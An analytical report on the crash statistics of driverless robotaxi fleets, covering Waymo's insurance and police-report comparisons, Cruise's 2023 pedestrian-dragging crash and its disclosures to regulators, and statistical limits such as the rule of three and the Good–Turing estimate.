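Third-party liability claims, in which someone asks a driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury, provide data that does not depend on police reports. People usually file these claims only if there is some case that the insured driver was responsible, so the count should exclude many crashes in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo car.

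Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's claims with those of privately owned cars insured in the same zip codes. Their early study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover report that Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers. They object that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its human customers drove, and that the study combined Phoenix and San Francisco, where driving conditions are very different.

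A larger study by Di Lillo and colleagues in 2024 extended the method to 25.3 million miles. Its results appear in Jang (2026), *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on how insurers should price robotaxi cover. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims:

| Compared with | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
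| --- | --- | --- |
| All insured human drivers | −88% | −92% |
| Human drivers of the latest generation of cars | −86% | −90% |

These percentages imply that the average insured driver would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Two injury claims is a small count, but the usual 95 percent interval for it ends at about seven, so the injury reduction is unlikely to be less than about 70 percent.

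Waymo published the 2024 study, and four of the study's six authors also wrote Waymo's papers on crash rates. Swiss Re's claims data are a separate source for human drivers, and a company cannot easily hide a claim from the insurer that has to pay it. Still, this is a joint study, and the IIHS work is more independent.

Insurers also have a standard way to decide how far to trust a small record. They estimate a city's risk by mixing its own experience with the average for all cities:

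*estimate = Z × the city's own record + (1 − Z) × the average across cities*

The weight *Z*, called credibility, grows with the number of crashes in the city and with how much cities truly differ. Jang applied a logarithmic version of this formula to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and obtained weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even for the city with the highest weight, an insurer should rely more on Waymo's overall average than on the local record. The IIHS city figures rest on far fewer crashes, so the ranking of the four cities deserves little trust.

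### Comparing types of crash without mileage

Jang's other study compares the mix of crash types and uses neither mileage nor claims. Its two firmest findings come from 828 federal incidents from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share that involved only one vehicle was 19 to 56 percent as large. The ranges come from different rules for deciding which crashes were serious enough to include, and both shares were lower for driverless cars under every rule.

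Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the crashes by type, using the companies' descriptions. Its crash types matched the coded fields in the federal data only 74 percent of the time. But it found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that the coded fields could confirm and wrongly added some others, so the true share of single-vehicle crashes is probably even smaller than Jang found.

The result on turns is less secure, because no coded field identifies those crashes. As a check, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But after weighting the human crashes to resemble the surroundings where robotaxis drive, Jang could no longer rule out that the driverless share was equal or larger.

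Jang also found that towing data can mislead about severity. The full set of reports, which runs to 2026, has 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Companies tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. The difference disappears when only tows of the other vehicle count. This supports the IIHS decision to look at why a car was towed.

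Jang found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were the striking car 0.121 times as often as they were the struck car (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23), far below the human ratio of 1. Without Waymo's crashes, the ratio is similar, at 0.143, but the interval runs from zero to 0.45, so the evidence about other companies is limited.

Driverless cars were also much more likely than human-driven cars to be stopped in some other kinds of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, 65 percent of the driverless cars were stopped, compared with 6 percent of the human-driven cars. Some of this difference is surely due to other people's bad driving, but robotaxis may also stop where drivers do not expect a stopped car. The data are not enough to separate these two explanations.

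### Empty cars

In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31 crashes, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with passengers aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the severity gap, but this estimate applies only to injuries per crash.

The IIHS numbers allow a rough correction to the injury rate per mile for cars driving empty. In 21 of the 64 crashes, someone was hurt or the report left the injury unclear. The rate of such crashes per mile was 75 percent below the human rate for the same group. If the crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as those with passengers, the 21 would become about 29 and the reduction would be 66 percent. The correction is imperfect because trips with and without passengers may differ in route and time of day.

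Waymo's cars have no driver to be hurt, which can lower their injury totals compared with those of human-driven cars. This has little effect on the 82 percent reduction in airbag crashes that Waymo reports. Some cars switch off the airbag at an empty passenger seat, but the count includes any airbag in any vehicle in the crash. Insurance claims are also less affected than injury totals, because a human driver who caused a crash would not normally claim against their own liability cover.

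Neither measure adjusts for the miles that robotaxis drive empty. A private car always carries its driver, but a robotaxi drives to its next passenger with nobody aboard, and those miles count towards its record. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their benefit to public safety if they add enough traffic. Waymo does not publish the share of its miles that are empty. If half were empty, replacing a mile in a private car would take two robotaxi miles, and the 68 percent reduction in crashes would shrink to about 37 percent. Human taxi drivers also travel between fares, so this adjustment does not apply where a robotaxi replaces a taxi.

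### Newer cars and better drivers

Vehicle age can account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Waymo's cars are recent models, while many human drivers have old cars without automatic emergency braking or similar aids. In the Swiss Re comparison with the latest generation of cars, the reductions are only two percentage points smaller, at 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries. This comparison does not isolate the technology perfectly, because people who own new cars may differ from other drivers in age or income.

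Drunk, tired and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark, because nobody has a crash rate for sober, attentive people. If removing them halved the human crash rate, from 4.06 to 2.03 per million miles, Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 37 percent lower. Halving is a generous guess, since careful drivers would still be hit by careless ones. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's rate of 1.56 is higher than half the human rate, which is 1.20, though that comparison relies on police records that probably miss many human crashes.

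Correcting the injury figures for empty cars and also halving the human rate would leave Waymo's injury rate about 32 percent below the halved human rate, but there are so few crashes that the interval around that estimate would include no difference. The IIHS data therefore support the claim that Waymo crashes less than existing drivers as a group, but they do not establish that it is safer than a careful driver.

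Professional drivers would be a natural comparison for a taxi service, but there is little good data on them, and Uber's drivers are the closest available match. Chen and Shladover found 15.5 crashes of any severity per million miles for Uber and 14.1 for driverless Waymo cars, but the Waymo figure rests on only 14 crashes in just under a million miles, so the difference is far too small to be meaningful. The comparison is also biased in both directions. It favors Uber because Waymo had to report every contact while Uber's drivers could leave minor ones unreported, and it favors Waymo because robotaxis at the time drove more at night, on emptier streets. Uber's drivers are also younger and more often male than drivers in general and work long hours, so they may not be a high safety standard.

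Kusano and colleagues used another ride-hail figure, 64.9 crashes per million miles, as a second benchmark for minor crashes in San Francisco. It is more than four times the Uber rate. Chen and Shladover think the study behind that figure, which Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company) cited to support its own record, may have counted some crashes twice and applied too high a rate to the whole city. Because the human figures differ so much, nobody can yet say whether Waymo has fewer minor crashes than people who drive for a living. None of these studies includes trained bus drivers or licensed taxi drivers.

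### Crash reports written by the companies

Robotaxi companies write the crash narratives that outside researchers read, and the wording measurably affects how crashes are classified. In 26 crashes, the coded damage locations showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model was instructed to ignore blame and use only the geometry of the contact, but Jang found that it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang therefore took the rear-end ratio from the coded fields. Companies fill in those fields too, but a damage location leaves less room for interpretation than a narrative.

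The IIHS researchers worked out which vehicle struck which from narratives that almost all contained redactions. Three traffic-safety specialists are probably harder to mislead than a language model. But even if they had missed crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle as often as the model did, the number of rear-end strikes by Waymo cars would rise only from two to about seven, and the reduction in such strikes would be 66 percent instead of 91. These errors would not affect the total crash rate, which does not depend on which vehicle struck the other.

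Facts missing from the narratives are a bigger concern for that total. In Jang's data, 18 percent of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the narrative never mentioned the airbag, and 46 percent of crashes with police involvement looked too minor because it never mentioned the police. IIHS guarded against the airbag problem by taking deployments from the federal data. These omissions are a good reason to prefer the cautious reading of the IIHS result, in which Waymo crashes about 40 percent less often than people, as a lower limit for crashes of all severities.

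### Two fleets in one city

Chen and Shladover's figures also show that an operating envelope limited to San Francisco's city streets was not enough to give a learned system a record like Waymo's. Cruise ran driverless cars in the city during roughly the same period, until October 2023. Chen and Shladover counted 44 Cruise crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles, or 61 per million, more than four times Waymo's rate. Both companies kept off the city's freeways and had to report any contact to the same federal regulator. Differences in neighbourhood and hours may explain some of the gap, but chance is a very unlikely explanation, because Cruise would have had only about ten crashes at Waymo's rate.

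## Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Cruise's much higher crash rate raises the question of whether Waymo's good record is due to operating envelopes in general or to Waymo in particular. Cruise drove about two million driverless miles in California in 2023, or 63 percent of the state's total, against 36 percent for Waymo, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024). Like Waymo, Cruise published a favourable comparison with human drivers, months before the crash that took its cars off the road.

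### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise's cars completed their first million driverless miles in February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Cruise (2023) announced that they had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in a similar environment, and in 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. It also claimed 92 percent fewer collisions in which its car was the "primary contributor". The cars had 36 collisions. In five of them, a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user touched a stationary Cruise car. Only one collision led to a reported injury, and it happened when a Cruise car was turning left across the path of a car going over 40 mph in a 25 mph zone.

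The human figures came from 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving between 2016 and 2018, which researchers at the University of Michigan (UMTRI) and Virginia Tech recorded with instruments in the cars. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that the study covered only the operating envelope Cruise first planned for San Francisco, which was the whole city except certain faster roads. The two universities' instruments did not detect minor crashes equally well, so Cruise built a statistical model to combine their data. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the result as 64.9 crashes per million miles, which Kusano and colleagues later used as a second benchmark for Waymo.

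With the finished benchmark, Cruise raised its claims to reductions of 65, 94 and 74 percent, as PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* reported. If those percentages still describe the first million miles, they imply very small numbers of collisions:

| Measure | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise's claimed reduction | Cruise collisions implied |
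| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All collisions | 64.9 | 65% | About 23 |
| Primary contributor | 32.45 | 94% | About 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | About 3 |

Cruise apparently counted only about 23 of its 36 collisions, leaving out those it thought human drivers would not have reported. Counting all 36 would have cut the reduction to 45 percent. The choice of benchmark mattered even more. Even with only 23 collisions, Cruise's rate would have been about 50 percent higher than the 15.5 for Uber's drivers, though the Uber figure probably misses some minor crashes.

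The claim about primary contributors is the weakest, because Cruise itself judged which of its collisions its cars had mainly caused and assumed that human drivers mainly cause half of theirs.

Cruise's injury claim rests on a total of about three events, which cannot include all five of its contacts with pedestrians and cyclists, although the human study counted every such crash as severe enough. Cruise may have considered these contacts too light for the human study to have detected. If all five counted, the reduction would be at most 57 percent. Even without them, the 95 percent confidence interval for three events runs from a 25 percent reduction to a 95 percent reduction.

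So the early average was favourable but fragile, and it did not reflect concerns NHTSA already had. The agency had been investigating hard braking by Cruise cars since December 2022, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in downtown San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used both reports to reconstruct what happened after the light turned green. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

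| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the junction | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane | Rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She comes back into the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
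| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The car's learned model predicted that she would be clear of its lane by the time it arrived, so the car kept accelerating towards her. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that speeding up was still wrong, because California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk and because the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise.

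Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software predicted paths for the two that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the impact, it lost track of her and identified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. When she entered the car's lane, the software still had no continuous track of her, though it had first detected her more than half a minute earlier. It braked because something was occupying the space ahead.

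Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Cruise had written that the car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent also thought a reasonable human driver could not have reacted that fast, although some drivers would have braked or swerved. The first impact is therefore weak evidence that the software drove worse than a person would have.

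The dragging is much stronger evidence. The Cruise software's response to a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified this collision as a side impact, and its response to side impacts was to pull over out of traffic. The woman was so close to the car that its body partly hid her from the lidar. A map error also contributed, since the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only after her body made a wheel slip, and could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

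Cruise's cars pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, but here that made the injuries worse. Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault in the narrow sense, so the system seems to have done what its designers built it to do in a situation they had not planned for.

All the conditions an operating envelope would list were ordinary. The crash happened on a city street with a 25 mph limit, in Cruise's home city, and neither report listed the weather or the light as a cause. The individual events were ordinary too, since people cross against signals and drivers fail to notice them. But Cruise staff called the combination "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which is close to what we would expect if the rare-novelty objection were right. The envelope may still have helped by keeping the car on slow streets, since a faster impact would have been more dangerous. The woman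 survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

### What the early average could not foretell

Cruise's recall covered software going back to October 2021, so its cars drove their entire first million miles with the flaw. The company estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in the first million miles was about 1 to 10 percent, so a record without one was likely whether or not the flaw existed.

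The crash came after about five million driverless miles, so the true rate may have been near the worse end of Cruise's range, though a single event is weak evidence. Even a flaw this rare would be expected to cause about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has now driven.

Cruise's average did contain some information. The October crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. But Cruise's advantage over human drivers was smaller in minor crashes. Chen and Shladover's separate count of 61 crashes per million driverless miles is only 6 percent below the human benchmark of 64.9 that Cruise had adopted, although their count includes light contacts that the benchmark may have missed.

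One of Cruise's measures would probably have excluded the October crash. The police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault", so Cruise could reasonably have said that its car was not the primary contributor. A measure based on blame helps judge how well a car obeys the rules, but it is little help in judging how the car responds after someone else makes a mistake.

Cruise's managers also relied on the average when they decided how to respond to the crash. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive Kyle Vogt called it an "edge case", weighed it against the fleet's overall safety record, and kept the cars running.

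### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard that the car had dragged the woman. The company met several government bodies that day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, the full video but did not mention the dragging because they thought the video would "speak for itself". Internet problems probably spoiled the video in three meetings. The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude.

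California's regulator gives a different account. According to California DMV (2023), the video its staff saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV staff. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. It was also working for General Motors, and Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

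Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA and included it only a month after the crash. A researcher who classified the crash from the first two reports would not have known about the dragging, which was the worst thing Cruise's software did.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country two days later and recalled the software on all 950 of them in November. Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi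 pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, ended Cruise's service. If he is right, the closure reflects more than how the cars drove, and a more candid company might have fixed the flaw and kept operating. But the DMV also cited the car's behavior in its order and expressed concern that other Cruise cars might respond just as badly to a pedestrian.

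### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

The public evidence on the remaining fleets is too thin to say whether they resemble Waymo or Cruise. The police-reportable crashes that IIHS counted up to the end of 2024 divide among the companies as follows:

| Company | Crashes | Driverless miles in the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 89, of which 64 driverless | 50.0 million |
| Cruise | 50 | About 5 million by October 2023 |
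| Zoox | 10 | Not published |
| All others | 10 | Not published |

Amazon's Zoox may have a good or bad safety record, depending on its mileage. Ten crashes would be few over ten million miles but many over one million. The counts also combine driverless and supervised trips, so dividing Cruise's 50 crashes by its five million driverless miles would not give a valid driverless crash rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident count depends on how risky a system is, how much people use it and how likely someone is to report an incident, and that the count alone cannot separate these factors. Press coverage can distort the count further. The Cruise crash alone led to 165 pieces of coverage.

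Companies describe supervision differently. On the federal form, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type for a driverless car, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only "none" as driverless gives 455 Waymo incidents from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined. Including cars with a remote operator raises the other companies' total to 121. Neither definition is clearly right, because a remote operator may be driving the car or may only be on call.

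Supervision is an even bigger problem for judging Tesla. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, with an employee in the front passenger seat. As with a Level 2 car, a crash rate for such trips would not measure the software alone. To compare Tesla with Waymo, an outsider would need to know how many miles Tesla's cars had driven with no employee on board and how many crashes happened during those miles.

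Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, operates mainly in China, as do WeRide and Pony.ai. Companies do not report crashes on Chinese roads to NHTSA, so these fleets barely appear in the data that IIHS and Jang used. Baidu's mileage would not show how safe Apollo Go is without comparable crash counts and a human benchmark for the same streets.

### Who publishes and who drops out

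The available evidence therefore comes mostly from one successful company, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A company with good results has every reason to publish them, and one with poor results can stay silent. A fleet that fails badly enough stops driving and accumulates no more miles, so anyone who looks only at today's large fleets will miss it, an error called survivorship bias.

Including Cruise more than doubles the crash rate in Chen and Shladover's figures, from about 14 per million miles for Waymo alone to about 34 for both fleets together. In 2023, the combined figure would have been a better guide for a city official who wanted to know what to expect from a driverless fleet with a Californian permit, because nobody yet knew which company would last.

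Survivorship bias does not weaken Waymo's own record. That record covers over 271 million miles, and independent researchers have broadly confirmed the results, so Waymo is not simply the lucky one among several equally risky fleets. The bias matters when someone uses Waymo's results to predict how another company's cars will perform, on the grounds that those cars also have an approved operating envelope.

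The other companies may have reasons unrelated to safety for not publishing their records. NHTSA does not require them to publish mileage, and they may not want competitors to know how fast they are growing. A small fleet also has little to gain from publishing, since a handful of crashes gives an interval too wide to support a conclusion. Disclosure is also weak evidence of safety, since Cruise published a detailed safety comparison and a list of its collisions while its software still contained the flaw that later caused one of its cars to drag a pedestrian.

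California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report the miles they drive, which is why Cruise's and Waymo's 2023 mileage in the state is public. A similar federal rule that separated driverless miles from supervised ones would let researchers calculate rates for Tesla and Zoox without waiting for either company to decide its figures were good enough to publish.

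## What mileage can and cannot prove about rare events

Mileage figures from every company would let researchers compare how often the fleets crash. They would help much less with events so rare that a fleet has had only one or two, or none. When a fleet has had none, how much that proves depends mainly on how many miles it has driven.

### The rule of three

Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at an average rate of *r* per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the others. Over *n* miles, a fleet should expect *rn* such crashes. Under the Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses for its crash counts, the chance of having none is:

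*chance of no crashes = e^(−rn)*

A fleet with no crashes may be safe or just lucky. Statisticians therefore calculate the highest event rate that would still give a clean record at least a 5 percent chance. If a fleet has had no events in *n* miles, this 95 percent upper limit is the natural logarithm of 20 divided by *n*, or about 3/*n* events per mile. This approximation is called the rule of three.

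A crash-free record can only put an upper limit on a fleet's crash rate. A fleet whose true rate is one crash per *n* miles has a 37 percent chance of driving *n* miles without one. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) used this to argue against mileage as proof of safety. They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and wanted formal rules for safe driving instead. They compared a perfect car, which never has an accident, with a flawed car, which has one with probability *p* in each trial. They proved that the flawed car has at least a 13.5 percent chance of a clean record after 1/*p* trials (close to 37 percent for small *p*). If that happened, a tester who had seen only those trials could not tell the two cars apart.

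The proof is sound, but it only covers 1/*p* trials. After 3/*p* trials the flawed car's chance of a clean record is 5 percent, and after 5/*p* it is below 1 percent. Testers can therefore catch a flaw of any given frequency if they drive a few times more miles. They can never rule out all rarer flaws, so they cannot use mileage to certify a car as perfect.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

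The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

At the time, this looked out of reach. Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each covering about 140 miles a day, drives 4 million miles a week and would need only 16 months.

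The 275 million miles assume that nobody dies. Claims that allow for some deaths need far more driving:

| Claim about deaths, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20 percent lower | 5 billion |
| The same, with an 80 percent chance that the test succeeds | 11 billion |
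| The same, if the true rate is only 5 percent lower | 215 billion |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before they sell the cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the roads. Waymo's record supports this, because nearly all its miles come from a service that was already open to the public.

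The figures in the billions deserve some caution because they are based on the Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized RAND and others for using it. The problem hardly affects the 5 billion miles, because a fleet would expect about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the bell curve to work well. It does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve.

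But the objection is correct for large improvements. If a fleet's death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give it an 80 percent chance of proving that it was safer after about 177 million miles. That figure is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles, during which the fleet could have no more than two deaths and still prove that it was safer. So if robotaxis reduce deaths as much as Waymo's cars seem to reduce injuries, a large fleet could prove that it is safer within a few years.

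### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo's published record covers 271.3 million miles, about a week's driving short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. That threshold applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal, whoever caused them.

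For a fleet with some fatal crashes, the upper limit is the rate at which so few would have had only a 5 percent chance:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit on the expected number | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.9 |

These limits are one-sided because the question is only how high the rate could be. The two-sided interval used earlier for Waymo's three serious crashes has a slightly higher upper limit, 8.77.

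None of these limits is below the national death rate of 1.09, but the fair comparison is with the number of passenger vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile on surface streets in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. The national rate counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. It also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile, and it changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Waymo also advises against using a national average.

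The fair human rate may well be higher than 1.09. Waymo's human benchmark for serious injury or worse is 21 per 100 million miles. If, purely for illustration, one in ten of those crashes were fatal, the human rate would be 2.1. Waymo's record would then be significantly better with no fatal crashes or one, but not with two. The second crash would count even if a speeding driver had caused it by hitting a stationary Waymo car.

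### What total harm implies about surprises

Injuries are common enough to support much firmer conclusions. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would usually be enough to detect a 20 percent reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo has driven well over that. The injury record is also the strongest answer to the rare-novelty objection.

If city streets keep producing situations that nobody has foreseen, Waymo's cars must have met a great many of them in 271 million miles. Any injuries that resulted are already in the total:

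*injury rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs × chance that it leads to an injury crash)*

Crash totals include crashes caused by unforeseen situations, even if nobody listed those situations or recognised them as new. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Even if unforeseen situations caused all 183, that would be only 18 percent of the number human drivers would have had in all situations. The true share is probably much smaller, since 88 of the crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which are among the most familiar kinds.

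The argument from mileage is a good one about the past, but it extends to the future only if the coming miles resemble the earlier ones, the software stays the same, the cars fail independently of one another, and no single event is far worse than those seen so far.

Future miles may not resemble past ones even in cities Waymo already serves, because some rare events depend on elapsed time rather than distance driven. A major earthquake affects every car in a city at once, perhaps once in several decades. A fleet that drives 100 million miles in a year has still been exposed to only one year of earthquake risk, so enlarging the fleet adds almost no evidence about earthquakes. Waymo also updates its software regularly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing must start again after any change to the planning code. That requirement is too strict if most changes are small, but the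 271 million miles were still not all driven with the same software.

Independence matters because 4,000 cars with the same flaw are not 4,000 separate tests of it. Suppose an event that makes many cars fail together happens once every 271 million miles on average. There is a 37 percent chance that the fleet has not experienced it yet, in which case the injury rate does not reflect it.

Waymo's record shows 841 fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers. A rare event that occurred once in 271 million miles would have to cause about 841 injury crashes each time to cancel that advantage. For serious-injury crashes, the number is only 55. Causing 841 injury crashes would require something like a fifth of the fleet to injure people at once, which is hard to imagine except after a cyberattack or a disastrous update. An event that caused 55 serious-injury crashes is less unlikely.

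Waymo also counts a crash once however many people are hurt, partly because federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash. If a robotaxi drove into a crowd and seriously injured 55 people, it would add only one crash to the count behind Waymo's published serious-injury rate. Measuring severity properly would require counting injured people as well as crashes.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

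A fleet's history also contains some information about kinds of failure that have not yet happened. But the rule of three does not apply to all of them together, because that group is chosen after looking at the results. Every fleet has, by definition, had none of the failures it has not seen, so their absence is not evidence that they are rare.

The Good–Turing estimate avoids this mistake. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

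*estimated rate of new types = types seen exactly once ÷ miles driven*

If a type of failure occurs at rate *r* per mile, the chance that it does not appear in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), and the chance that it appears exactly once is *rn* × e^(−*rn*). The expected combined rate of the unseen types is therefore the sum of *r* × e^(−*rn*) over all types, which equals the expected number of types seen once, divided by *n*. A record with many one-off failures suggests that many other types have yet to appear, while a record of the same few failures recurring suggests that the fleet has already encountered most types.

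In an invented example, engineers sort a fleet's failures by cause and find five types that each occurred once in 271 million miles. They would estimate that a new type appears every 54 million miles, or every 13 to 14 weeks at 4 million miles a week. With only five such types, the true interval could plausibly be anywhere from about six weeks to ten months. If the fleet grew fivefold, new types would appear about every three weeks at first, although the risk per mile would be no higher.

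The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. Engineers would expect a new type every 1.5 million miles if they treated each of Waymo's 183 injury crashes as unique, but almost no new types if they used only the eleven broad categories in Waymo's research, such as "pedestrian" or "single vehicle". Recall notices describe causes, but they cover only the failures that a company or the regulator judged to be safety defects.

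However failures are categorized, the estimate can never exceed the total failure rate, because each type seen only once accounts for only one failure. In the invented example, the fleet would encounter a new type of failure four times a year and could still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Surprises would then continue, which supports the rare-novelty objection, but the defender would be right that they have done little harm per mile.

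### The heavy-tail argument

Fixing problems as they appear is supposed to reduce the remaining surprises further. Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) gives a reason to doubt this. Surprises may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very rare types are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total. If so, fixing each problem achieves little, because the next one is nearly always of a different type.

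Two imaginary fleets show the effect. Each has one dangerous surprise per million miles, and its engineers permanently fix every type the first time it appears:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Types fixed after 100 million miles | Nearly always all 10 | About 100 |
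| Reduction in surprises | Almost 100 percent | About 0.1 percent |

The two fleets start with the same average, so their crash rates alone cannot distinguish them. The Good–Turing estimate can, because nearly every type that Fleet B has met appeared only once. Koopman's argument is therefore about how far correction can improve a fleet, and it is a serious problem for anyone who expects the surprises to run out.

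Fleet B's crash total included its surprises from the start, at one per million miles, so we can't conclude from them that the fleet is more dangerous than its average. If that rate is well below the human rate, the fleet can reach its safety ceiling and still be much safer than people.

Defenders can also question whether engineers fix surprises one at a time. Training a learned system on one situation may improve how it handles a whole family of similar ones, and engineers don't need to list situations for a general habit such as slowing down in odd scenes. But general habits can cause harm, as Cruise's habit of pulling over did. The imaginary fleets also leave out the new faults that an update can add while removing old ones.

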